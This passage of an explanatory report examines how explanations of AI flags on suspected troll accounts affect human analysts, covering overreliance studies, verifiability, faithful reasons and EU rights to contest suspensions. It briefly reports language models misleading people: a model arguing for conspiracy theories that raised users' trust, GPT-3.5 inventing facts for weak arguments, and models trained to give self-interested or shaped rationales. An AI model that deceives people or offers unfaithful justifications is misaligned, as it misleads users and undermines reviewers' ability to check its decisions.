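The researcher has to know which flags are right and report the results for right and wrong flags separately. Suppose that without explanations, reviewers accept 80 per cent of the correct flags and overrule 60 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations they accept 90 per cent of the correct flags but overrule only 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Their overall accuracy then depends on how many of the flags are right:

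| Flags that are right | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 78 per cent | 85 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 62 per cent | 44 per cent |

The reviewers behave the same way in all three rows. The explanations make them accept more flags, both right and wrong, which helps only if more than two thirds of the flags are right. In the earlier invented example, where troll accounts were rare, about 8 in 100 flags were right. A platform that counted only how many flags its analysts confirmed would see an improvement in every row.

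Reviewers' time is also worth measuring, since an explanation that halves the work without changing accuracy is valuable. Stated trust is less informative. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. People whose model argued for the theory found the model more informative and reported greater trust in AI than people whose model debunked it. Although these were conversations rather than reviews of flags, they show that trust can rise when a system misleads people.

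Decisions can also improve without more trust. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, asked 1,473 Americans which headlines they would share. Warning labels on false headlines made their choices more discerning. There was some evidence that explaining how the labels were produced helped further, although stated trust in the labels did not increase. The imaginary labelling system never made a mistake, so the experiment could not measure overreliance (following a system when it is wrong).

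### How well people find bots without help

No published experiment appears to have given analysts of influence operations flags with explanations and measured their decisions. The annotators who rated CDRBot's clues judged only the text and did not decide what to do about an account. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, surveyed Botometer users and reported that difficulty in interpreting its output can lead to fundamental misunderstandings. A survey cannot show whether an explanation would correct those misunderstandings.

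*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent baseline for people working without explanations. It used data from a five-day experiment on a private social network with 80 bots, which had learned by trial and error to promote positions on topics such as a wealth tax while avoiding an automatic detector. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 took an active part. Each day they listed the accounts they suspected, and nobody told them whether they were right.

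The researchers pooled the reports, giving more weight to participants who had reported more accurately. The pooled reports had a precision of 0.672, a recall of 0.513 and an F1 of 0.582. The weights came from the participants' results in the same experiment, so a platform without the correct answers would probably do somewhat worse. Participants did not measurably improve over the five days.

One detector reached an F1 of 0.678 by calling every account a bot, so an F1 of 0.582 is less impressive than it sounds. The detector's precision of 0.513 implies that about half the accounts in the evaluation were bots, a far higher share than an analyst would find on a real platform. Accuracy is a fairer comparison here. The pooled human reports were correct for 64.5 per cent of accounts, compared with 51.3 per cent for that detector.

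Detectors did better after the researchers trained them on some of the experiment's data. The best single detector reached an F1 of 0.749, and a weighted average of several detectors reached 0.745. Adding the human reports to that average raised its F1 to 0.761 and its precision from 0.831 to 0.871, with no loss of recall. (The paper also reports an F1 of 0.801 for a voting scheme, but the F1 calculated from the scheme's stated precision and recall is about 0.743.) Before this training, the people and the detectors had agreed little more often than chance, which probably explains why adding the reports improved the results.

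Software did the combining in this experiment, and the participants made their reports without seeing a classifier's score or an explanation. A platform could copy the method by recording each analyst's opinion before showing the score, then averaging the opinion and the score. Explanations should have to outperform this simple method, not just an analyst working alone.

### Professional moderators and tagged posts

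The most relevant experiment with professionals comes from content moderation. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 short texts each. They saw 800 posts in each of three formats:

- the post alone
- the post with a general description of the rule it supposedly broke
- the post with tagged words, such as one tag on the name of a group and another on a dehumanising comparison

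The researchers varied the order of the formats and rotated the posts among them, so differences between the posts could not explain the results. The general description made no difference to speed (an estimated 0.02 seconds). The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4 per cent of the average 18.14 seconds. Over eight hours of uninterrupted work, a moderator would review about 1,714 posts instead of 1,588.

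With the tags, nine moderators were significantly faster, 13 showed no significant change and three were slower. All three slower moderators had started with the tagged posts, so they may have been getting used to the unfamiliar material. Even so, 84 per cent of moderators preferred the tags to the other formats. Only 8 per cent consistently used the general descriptions, while 80 per cent looked at them only when in doubt.

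Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. This result is more informative because the experiment included deliberate errors. In each block of 800 posts, 80 broke no rule but came with an explanation of a supposed violation, much like a false flag. The 25 moderators made 2,000 judgements of these posts per explanation format, and the false explanations did not detectably lower accuracy. Another 80 posts were hateful but had the wrong words tagged, and accuracy did not detectably fall on those either.

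People wrote the explanations, and the researchers edited some of them to introduce errors. The researchers did not use a model's explanations because the best available model reached an F1 of only about 53 per cent, and that many mistakes would have hidden the value of correct tags. The experiment therefore shows what good tags can do, but it did not test the tags a current system would produce.

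The bigger difference is that the evidence for an account flag is spread across many posts. A moderator who sees tags in a hateful post can read the rest of it in seconds, and the moderators said they still needed to for context. An analyst who spent five seconds on each of the Ohio account's 400 posts would need 33 minutes. Good highlights could save analysts far more time than they saved moderators at Snapchat, but analysts would also be more tempted to read nothing else.

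In another moderation experiment, *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with 454 crowdworkers and 30 posts, including ten with subtle stereotypes and ten that looked offensive but weren't. The explanations spelled out what a post implied about a group, or why it was harmless. They slowed people down, but those written by experts raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points overall and by 7.2 points on the subtle stereotypes. Explanations from GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on the subtle stereotypes by only 2.4 points.

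Both kinds of explanation increased the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15. Naming only the targeted group, in a word or two, also added about four seconds, so most of the delay probably came from thinking rather than reading. The extra time may help a newcomer who would otherwise miss a stereotype. The tags helped Snapchat's moderators find what they already knew to look for.

The experts' explanations were always right, but the crowdworkers who saw them correctly classified posts as toxic or non-toxic only 80.4 per cent of the time, so they did not simply copy the explanations. Wrong explanations could still mislead them. When GPT-3.5 described one subtly toxic post as harmless, 39.8 per cent of the workers who saw its explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent of those who saw no explanation.

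### Highlighted words can raise or lower reliance

X-Troll's highlights resemble the keyword explanations that Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested on the public in *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*. Participants reviewed a stream of true and false news stories and chose 12 to share. An AI assistant gave a verdict on each story, and the researchers had arranged for it to be right on three of every four. Some participants could also see which keywords had most influenced each verdict, based on attention weights.

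People who saw the keywords agreed with the assistant on 51 per cent of stories, compared with about 70 per cent for every other group that had an assistant. They estimated its accuracy at 46 per cent, while those who saw verdicts without explanations estimated 53 per cent. Many noticed that the assistant relied on keywords and thought this was a poor way to detect fake news. Mohseni and colleagues regard this lower trust as an appropriate response to the assistant's limited logic.

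That is a reasonable judgement of the method, but the assistant was still right 75 per cent of the time. Losing trust in it is useful only if people reject its wrong verdicts more than its right ones, and the agreement figures don't separate the two. They also include only stories where the participant opened the verdict. The keyword group used the assistant less than the group that saw every kind of explanation, so some of the low agreement may have come from ignoring it.

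The group given every kind of explanation shared the highest proportion of true stories, about 75 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for people who had no assistant. However, adding explanations did not significantly improve on the results from the assistant's verdicts alone.

Highlights had the opposite effect on reliance in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019). Participants labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with a classifier's verdicts on screen. Some saw the four words that had most influenced each verdict highlighted, some saw four random words highlighted, and some saw no highlights. The influential words were largely faithful, since on their own they reproduced 98 per cent of the most accurate classifier's verdicts.

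That classifier was 97 per cent accurate. When it was wrong, people without highlights switched from a right answer to its wrong one in 6 per cent of the cases where they could have. The rate rose to 17 per cent with random highlights and 36 per cent with faithful ones. People also corrected their own mistakes slightly more often with faithful highlights (32 per cent) than without highlights (26 per cent). Yet those who saw faithful highlights reported less trust in the classifier, averaging 2.7 out of 5 compared with 3.0.

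Each group had only about 32 people, and each person saw at most one error from the accurate classifier, so the 36 per cent represents at most a dozen people. The difference also disappeared with a classifier that was 76 per cent accurate, where the three rates were between 11 and 13 per cent. The result is too weak to show that faithful highlights usually mislead people, but it is a reason not to assume that highlights which pass the sufficiency test will help an analyst reject a wrong flag.

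### When a written explanation is convincing but wrong

A summary can mislead more easily than highlights because it puts the argument into words. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect in fact-checking. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Depending on their group, they saw explanations from GPT-3.5, passages from Wikipedia, both or neither. Another group saw arguments from GPT-3.5 both for and against each claim.

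The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, split by whether GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation of the claim reached the right answer.

| What participants saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61 | 49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| An explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Arguments for both answers | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and an explanation | 87 | 43 |

Overall, people did about equally well with explanations (74 per cent) and passages (73 per cent), but they spent one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. Those averages favour explanations, but when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation scored well below the 49 per cent they managed with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests they noticed nothing unusual.

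On these figures, explanations work better than passages only if the model is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 was right on 78 per cent of the claims. An explanation of a flag always supports the flag, so if most flags in a queue are wrong, most of the explanations will be too. The threshold would be different for analysts, and the column for wrong explanations rests on only about 70 judgements per group, but explanations would probably still do worse than passages in such a queue.

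Current models are right much more often than GPT-3.5, so they give fewer bad explanations. The remaining ones may be harder to recognise, because a model that writes better would contradict itself less often. When participants had no passages to help them but reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41 per cent of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself.

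Showing people arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but it also lowered accuracy from 87 to 73 per cent on the claims GPT-3.5 had got right. People often chose whichever argument sounded stronger, and GPT-3.5 could invent a fact to support the weaker side. For the Ohio account, a second summary arguing that a real mother runs it would remind the analyst of an innocent explanation. That summary would help more if every statement in it cited a post.

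Explanations based on different kinds of evidence can also conflict. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, tested "content" explanations, about a claim's wording and tone, and "social" explanations, about the speaker and the context. GPT-4o wrote both kinds, and participants did not see its final verdict. In the first experiment, 213 people judged claims about COVID-19:

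| Explanation | Accuracy (per cent) | Rated usefulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | not applicable |
| Content | 73.1 | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6 | 4.55 |
| Both, in agreement | 85.1 | 5.74 |
| Both, in conflict | 60.6 | 4.84 |

People found conflicting explanations more useful than a single one, although their accuracy was not significantly better than with no explanation. Surveying analysts about their preferences could therefore lead to the wrong design. In a second experiment with 231 people, accuracy with conflicting explanations was between 22 and 36 per cent, depending on the topic and which explanation came first. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so participants must have followed the wrong explanation more often than the right one.

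Agreement between GPT-4o's two explanations made people more accurate on the 24 claims that Gong and colleagues selected and reviewed for their experiments, but it was a poor sign of reliability in the larger pool of claims. There, GPT-4o's verdict was right 87 per cent of the time when its explanations conflicted and only 44 per cent when they agreed. An analyst therefore shouldn't count paragraphs about an account's posts and its contacts as independent confirmation if the same generator wrote both.

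### Results from other kinds of decision

Overreliance also occurs outside moderation and fact-checking. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase the gain, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

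*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). Because the comparison was with whichever was better, this doesn't mean that AI made people worse than they were without it. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

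The experiment by Si and colleagues fits this pattern. GPT-3.5's explanations were right 78 per cent of the time, but the people who read them were right only 74 per cent of the time. Analysts at a platform may be in a stronger position than those crowdworkers because they may also see logins, devices and payment records, while a text classifier has only the posts. The pooled results suggest that combining an analyst with a classifier is more likely to succeed when the analyst uses that additional evidence than when the analyst rereads the words the classifier has already used.

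### Explanations that are cheap to verify

Fok and Weld (2023) try to explain these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer with little effort. They define improvement as complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. Someone has to decide whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit, and an AI answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person must solve the maze or trust the answer. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it and confirm the answer in seconds. This works even if the AI is often wrong, because the person can catch its mistakes and solve only those mazes unaided.

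Fok and Weld list 29 published results from experiments on AI advice. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI did better together than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three people did as well with just the AI's answer and its confidence. Five of the 29 tested highlighted text, on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and fake reviews, and none showed a clear benefit.

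The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and they could easily have classified an explanation as verifiable because it had succeeded. Si and colleagues' results also complicate the theory. One group had both the explanation and the Wikipedia passages, with citations connecting them, which should have made checking easier. They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they were evidently reading, but when the explanation was wrong they were right only 43 per cent of the time. Supplying the evidence isn't enough if checking it still takes several minutes and the passages don't always show whether the claim is true.

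The maze also shows that an explanation can sometimes verify only one of two possible answers. A valid path proves that the answer is "yes", but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that the answer is "no", since another path may exist. Similarly, an analyst can sometimes confirm coordination from an explanation of a flag, but a bad explanation doesn't clear the account.

For an account flag, the theory turns on what an analyst can check within a few minutes:

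| Explanation | What the analyst can check quickly | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted phrase | Whether the account posted those words | Whether genuine users write the same things, and who runs the account |
| Written summary | Any statement that links to a specific post | General claims about 400 posts, and any claim of coordination without evidence |
| List of linked accounts | The shared posts and their times | Whether the overlap is more than chance, and whether the people involved are deceiving anyone |

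The theory predicts that highlighting "ask who counts the ballots" will not help analysts separate right flags from wrong ones. They can find the phrase in seconds, but that doesn't verify the flag. Highlights might still expose an obviously bad reason, such as a space before exclamation marks. Fok and Weld accept that explanations sometimes work this way, as when a lung cancer detector highlights something outside the lung. But the flag could be right even if the reason was bad, so the analyst would have to investigate the account from the beginning.

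A summary should do somewhat better if each statement links to the posts it is based on, because the analyst can then catch invented claims. Without links, checking a statement like "repeatedly casts doubt on the honesty of elections" means reading much of the timeline, and the theory predicts that most analysts will instead judge it by how it sounds. Results on wrong explanations in fact-checking suggest that they will usually accept it.

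The list of linked accounts is the closest of the three to a path through the maze, because reviewers can quickly check the shared reposts and their times. If the list also gives the overlap expected by chance, a reviewer could confirm within minutes that the accounts are unusually similar, though not that they are deceptive. Nobody has tested these predictions on account flags.

### Does the explanation have to be faithful?

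Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. Suppose a text classifier flags the Ohio account because of its exclamation marks, and a separate program then finds the 20 shared reposts. A list of those reposts would not faithfully explain the classifier's score, but it could still help the analyst reach the right decision about the account.

This is a good argument for attaching evidence to a flag as well as explaining the classifier. But the platform should label the two differently, because an analyst who mistook the reposts for the classifier's reason would think it had detected coordination and might trust its next flag too much. A program that searches for incriminating links after every flag will find some by chance, so it needs the same statistical correction as any other search for coordinated accounts. The platform still needs faithful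 explanations to discover that the classifier depends on exclamation marks and to fix it, and Fok and Weld agree that such explanations are useful for debugging.

They also question the usual definition of appropriate reliance, because it depends on whether the AI turns out to be right, which the person doesn't know when deciding. They instead consider it appropriate to follow the AI when it is more likely than the person to be right. Suppose past audits show that a certain type of flag is right 95 per cent of the time, and that analysts judging such accounts on their own are right 80 per cent of the time. An analyst who has no further evidence and follows the flag has relied on it appropriately, even if that flag turns out to be wrong.

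The alternative definition suits daily work, where analysts may never learn whether a flag was right. But it requires audits for each type of flag, and in an experiment with known answers, the outcome still matters most. Neither definition replaces measuring accuracy. Fok and Weld describe two people who can always tell when an AI is right and who solve the remaining cases themselves. The AI is right 10 per cent of the time, and on their own the two people are right 80 and 50 per cent of the time. Both rely on the AI perfectly, but one reaches 82 per cent accuracy and the other 55 per cent.

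### An experiment with analysts

A platform could compare the explanations by giving analysts the same flags with highlighted phrases, a linked summary, a list of connected accounts or no explanation. Each analyst should record an opinion before seeing the score or the explanation, so that the platform can also test the simple average of human and machine judgements. The flagged accounts should include genuine campaigners as well as accounts known to belong to coordinated campaigns. The platform should report how many correct flags analysts accepted, how many wrong ones they overruled, and how long they took.

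The experiment's ability to detect overreliance depends on the number of wrong flags analysts judge. The platform would need about 385 judgements of wrong flags per format to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent in the share that analysts overrule. Twenty analysts who each judged 20 wrong flags per format would provide 400. The platform could need more, because one analyst's judgements tend to resemble each other, or fewer if every analyst works with every format, as the moderators at Snapchat did.

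## Using an explanation to contest a flag

Suppose the classifier from the earlier example, where one account in 1,000 belonged to a campaign, screens a platform with 1,000,000 accounts. It raises 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so only 8.3 per cent of the flags are correct. Analysts then review every flag using an explanation. If the explanations lead them to reject 60 per cent of the wrong flags but also 5 per cent of the correct ones, 855 correct flags and 3,996 wrong ones remain, which raises the correct share to 17.6 per cent.

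The review clears 5,994 genuine users and only 45 inauthentic accounts, but if the platform suspends every account that is still flagged, more than four in five of the suspended accounts will belong to genuine users. Analysts would have to reject over 91 per cent of the wrong flags for even half of the remaining ones to be correct. A better classifier would help more. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of genuine accounts instead of 1 per cent, 68 per cent of the flags left after the same review would be correct.

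Appeals add another check, because the owners of those 3,996 accounts know who runs them. If half of these owners appeal and win, and one in 20 operators of inauthentic accounts also wrongly wins an appeal, about 29 per cent of the remaining suspensions are correct. All these rates are invented, but they show why a platform can't leave the problem to its reviewers, and why its explanations to suspended users matter.

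### Reviewing the Ohio account

An analyst can split the summary of the Ohio account into separate claims.

| Claim | How to check it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The account presents itself as an Ohio mother | Read the profile and posts | Nothing, since it does |
| The persona is false | Examine logins, devices and payment records | Years of logins from one Ohio household, on devices that no other account uses |
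| It repeatedly doubts the honesty of elections | Count the posts | Nothing, since it does |
| Its wording matches a campaign | Compare its posts with the campaign's and with those of genuine users who discuss ballots | Genuine users match the campaign just as closely |
| Its timing matches a campaign | Compare its posting times with those of named accounts | No more overlap than chance predicts |
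| The campaign is foreign | Examine the evidence about who runs the campaign | The platform can't identify any campaign |

Two of these claims are true, but they would also be true of a real mother who distrusts elections, so confirming them does not support the flag. The claim that the persona is false matters most, and the posts alone can't show whether it is true. Login records are better evidence, though an operator can disguise a location. An identity document would show that a real woman exists, but not that nobody pays her to post. Strong evidence that one private person runs the account, together with no unusual links to other accounts, should overturn the flag.

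Suppose the account is genuine and most of its score came from the spaces before its exclamation marks, as in the earlier test where removing those spaces cut the score from 0.92 to 0.35. The platform suspends the account and sends its owner the summary. She disputes the summary's claim about timing in her appeal, explaining that she posts during her lunch break and after her children are in bed. The analyst checks the times and agrees with her.

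The classifier never received the times, so the score is still 0.92. If the analyst rejects the appeal because the score remains high, the account holder loses her account even though she disproved the stated reason. If the analyst restores the account, the classifier may flag it again the following week, along with other people who type the same way. She could have answered the real reason in one sentence by explaining that she taught French for years and that French usage puts a space before an exclamation mark.

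An unfaithful explanation can also help a campaign. If the account belonged to a troll operation, its operator could disprove the claim about timing just as easily, and an analyst who thought timing was the main reason for the flag might restore the account.

When an appeal refutes a reason, a simple safeguard is to remove or change the disputed feature and rescore the account. If the score stays at 0.92, the analyst knows that it rests on other features, which the owner hasn't yet had a chance to address.

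### An explanation that changed in two days

Meta's mistaken suspension of the No Kings account shows how this can happen. Legum reported that Meta first said very frequent activity can trigger automated systems. The organisers rejected this explanation, saying they had shared only a handful of updates and some livestreams, according to NefoGO's *Meta Apologizes After Automated Error Suspends Voting Rights Protest Group on Instagram*.

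Two days later, Meta gave a different reason. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that Instagram's engineers had traced the alarm to "reading" activity. If that is right, the organisers had been disputing the wrong reason, and they couldn't have found the actual cause by counting their posts. Outsiders can't verify the later explanation either.

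Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reported that Meta also blamed system errors for other restrictions that autumn, including on Lula's campaign in Brazil and a Florida Senate candidate. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) argues that such "technical incidents" increasingly serve as an excuse to evade accountability. The errors may well be real, but an account holder who is told only of "an error in our systems" has nothing to check.

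People with less public attention may have a harder time contesting a flag. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Meta blocks the accounts of organisations and individuals without giving a clear reason. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reported that the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans.

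### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users in the EU a right to reasons. (A mother in Ohio couldn't rely on it, but one in Lyon could.) Under Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform that suspends an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms must send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must include:

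- the facts and circumstances that the platform relied on
- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision
- the law or rule that the platform applied, and why the content breaches it
- how the user can challenge the decision

The information in the statement must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and must allow the user to challenge the decision effectively. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement the most developed existing example of a record that the law prescribes for each decision.

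The words "relied on" matter for the Ohio summary because the classifier didn't rely on timing. A statement that gave timing as a reason would appear to break the rule, unless an analyst had checked the times and relied on them. The article is less clear about an account that a platform suspends purely because of its logins and devices. The platform might argue that these are not content the user provided, and that it therefore owes no statement.

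Article 17 also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", and the act's introductory text mentions bots and fake accounts as ways of spreading it. A network of fake accounts that sells diet pills may therefore get no reasons, while one that spreads political messages should. Because the platform itself judges whether the exemption applies, a genuine shop that a classifier mistakes for a spam network could also get no reasons, though it could still go to court.

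Article 20, in the Council of the EU's text, gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user's conduct doesn't warrant it, and it must explain the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means".

That requirement applies only to the complaint. In the opening example, Article 20 would not stop the platform from suspending all 10,890 flagged accounts automatically and involving a person only when an owner complained. Supervision may also achieve little if the supervisor only skims a summary, since wrong explanations often persuaded reviewers in experiments. A user who loses the complaint can go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform, or to court.

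Article 15 requires yearly reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. These indicators can be misleading when inauthentic accounts are rare. The classifier in the opening example classifies 99 per cent of all accounts correctly, yet 92 per cent of its flags are wrong. A platform could truthfully publish the first figure, but someone contesting a flag needs to know how often flags are wrong.

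EU data protection law goes further for some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025, case C-203/22), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. But the assessment firm gave her information that showed very good credit, and told her that it had weighted certain personal data equally. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear indications that this information was "contrary to the facts".

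The Court ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. In effect, the explanation had to be faithful. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because such explanations are not concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

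For the Ohio account, such an explanation could be: "Without the spaces before your exclamation marks, your score would have been 0.35, and we would not have flagged you." This is short and she could respond to it, but changing one factor at a time can miss factors that work together, as with the credit notice. The right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A platform might argue that a suspension isn't significant enough, or that the right doesn't apply because an analyst approved the decision.

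### How specific the stated reasons are

Platforms must also submit their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted between March and October 2024. All eight filled in the required fields, but Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never used the optional ones, which could have provided context.

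One required field gives the type of violation. On average across the platforms, 41 per cent of recent statements used a catch-all category that covers everything from age restrictions to nudity, compared with 43 per cent when the database was new.

Statements about accounts were often just as vague. TikTok suspended a large number of accounts on 10 May 2024, but its statements were too generic for the researchers to tell why. During a surge on 29 September, Facebook cited section 3.2 of Meta's terms, which sets out what people may share and do on Meta's products. A user told only that they had broken this section would have no specific claim to refute.

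The database's design contributes to the problem. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out that it has no dedicated field to show that an action targets an account instead of a post, so platforms have to file account actions under "other" and explain them in free text. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, add that most of the database's 17 categories name a harm, and that none fits a decision about who may hold an account. They also note that the law offers no benchmark for "as precise and specific as reasonably possible".

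Ranucci and colleagues tested the categories by having GPT-4.1 sort the written rules of 31 online services into them. The model used one catch-all category for 21.4 per cent of its assignments, although it faced no legal risk. This is weak evidence, because the model's assignments often differed from those of the one person who checked a sample, especially for that category. Their stronger evidence is that the official definitions overlap, so a platform can often correctly choose either a specific category or the catch-all.

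The public records don't include posts or personal data, so some users may have received more detail than researchers could see. But an outsider can't tell from these records what the reasons for a suspension were in any detail, or whether they were faithful.

### Whether a reason must be faithful

The Vienna court made a strong argument for requiring faithful reasons. It reasoned that people's right to information would be "meaningless and useless" if they could not verify what they received, because a company could supply incorrect information. On this view, the Ohio mother's appeal about timing never challenged the real decision, however good her evidence was.

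*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) argues for a different standard. It describes accountability as giving an account of one's conduct to others who can question and judge it. They judge the account, since nobody can observe the mental process behind it. The paper proposes treating a model's rationale as the same kind of testimony, even if the model wrote it after the decision. Regulators could then look for patterns in these rationales, and affected users would have something concrete to contest.

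Their experiments, which used moral dilemmas instead of account flags, give this some support. They trained versions of three language models on rules of thumb rewritten to justify self-interest. One model, LLaMA, then gave self-interested reasons, such as protecting someone's reputation, in about 85 per cent of the rationales that people coded. The rationales thus revealed something about how the developers had trained the model.

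But the same model gave only moral reasons once the researchers added an instruction favouring honesty and fairness. A platform could similarly shape the reasons in its summaries by changing the generator's instructions. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a clear, consistent justification for a harmful action is harder to contest than a muddled one.

Another difference is that in their experiments, the same model chose the action and explained it, whereas a separate generator that summarises a classifier's flag plays no part in producing that flag. Its summary may be a useful statement of the platform's position, but it is poor evidence of how the classifier reached its score.

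A reason written after the decision could still support a challenge if the platform were bound by it. If the Ohio mother disproved the claim about timing, the platform would have to restore her account, or give another reason and let her answer that too. This would protect her without requiring anyone to understand the classifier, and it would give the platform an incentive to check its summaries before sending them. The drawback is that some troll accounts would be restored because their summaries were badly written.

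The faithful reason also depends on who made the decision. If an analyst suspends an account because it shares reposts with another account, those reposts are the faithful reason for the suspension, even if the classifier flagged the account for its punctuation. The notice should give both reasons, because the owner might want to dispute either.

### Informing the owner without informing the operator

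Faithful reasons are also the most useful to a campaign's operators. If a notice lists spaces before exclamation marks as a reason for the flag, a genuine user can explain the habit, but an operator can quickly remove it from every account. A vaguer notice, such as "your writing style resembles that of known campaigns", reveals less to operators, but a genuine user can hardly respond to it.

In the opening example, 82 per cent of the notices sent after review would go to genuine users, which is a strong argument for openness. Operators also learn from suspensions, since someone who runs fifty accounts can compare the suspended ones with the rest. A genuine user usually has too few accounts to do this. But one detailed notice could help an operator protect thousands of accounts, so the number of notices doesn't measure the harm.

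How much a platform discloses should depend on the evidence. Showing users their own posts usually gives away little. Naming linked accounts shows an operator how much of the network the platform has found, and it may expose other people's data if some of those accounts are genuine. Disclosing exact thresholds and device signals would help an operator a lot but most genuine users very little. Signals that a campaign can hide only by giving up some of its reach are also safer to disclose than signals it can change without losing anything, such as a typing habit.

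An independent reviewer can examine evidence that the platform withholds from the user. In the credit case, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company wanting to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. The ruling doesn't deal with influence campaigns, but a platform could use a similar arrangement for flags. The user would get the main claims and the relevant posts, while the reviewer would get all the evidence and could rescore an edited version of the account.

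The reviewer would still need the user's help, because nobody could guess from the evidence that the Ohio mother had taught French. The reviewer could ask her several questions about how she writes, only one of them about punctuation, so that she could give the innocent explanation without learning which habit led to the flag.
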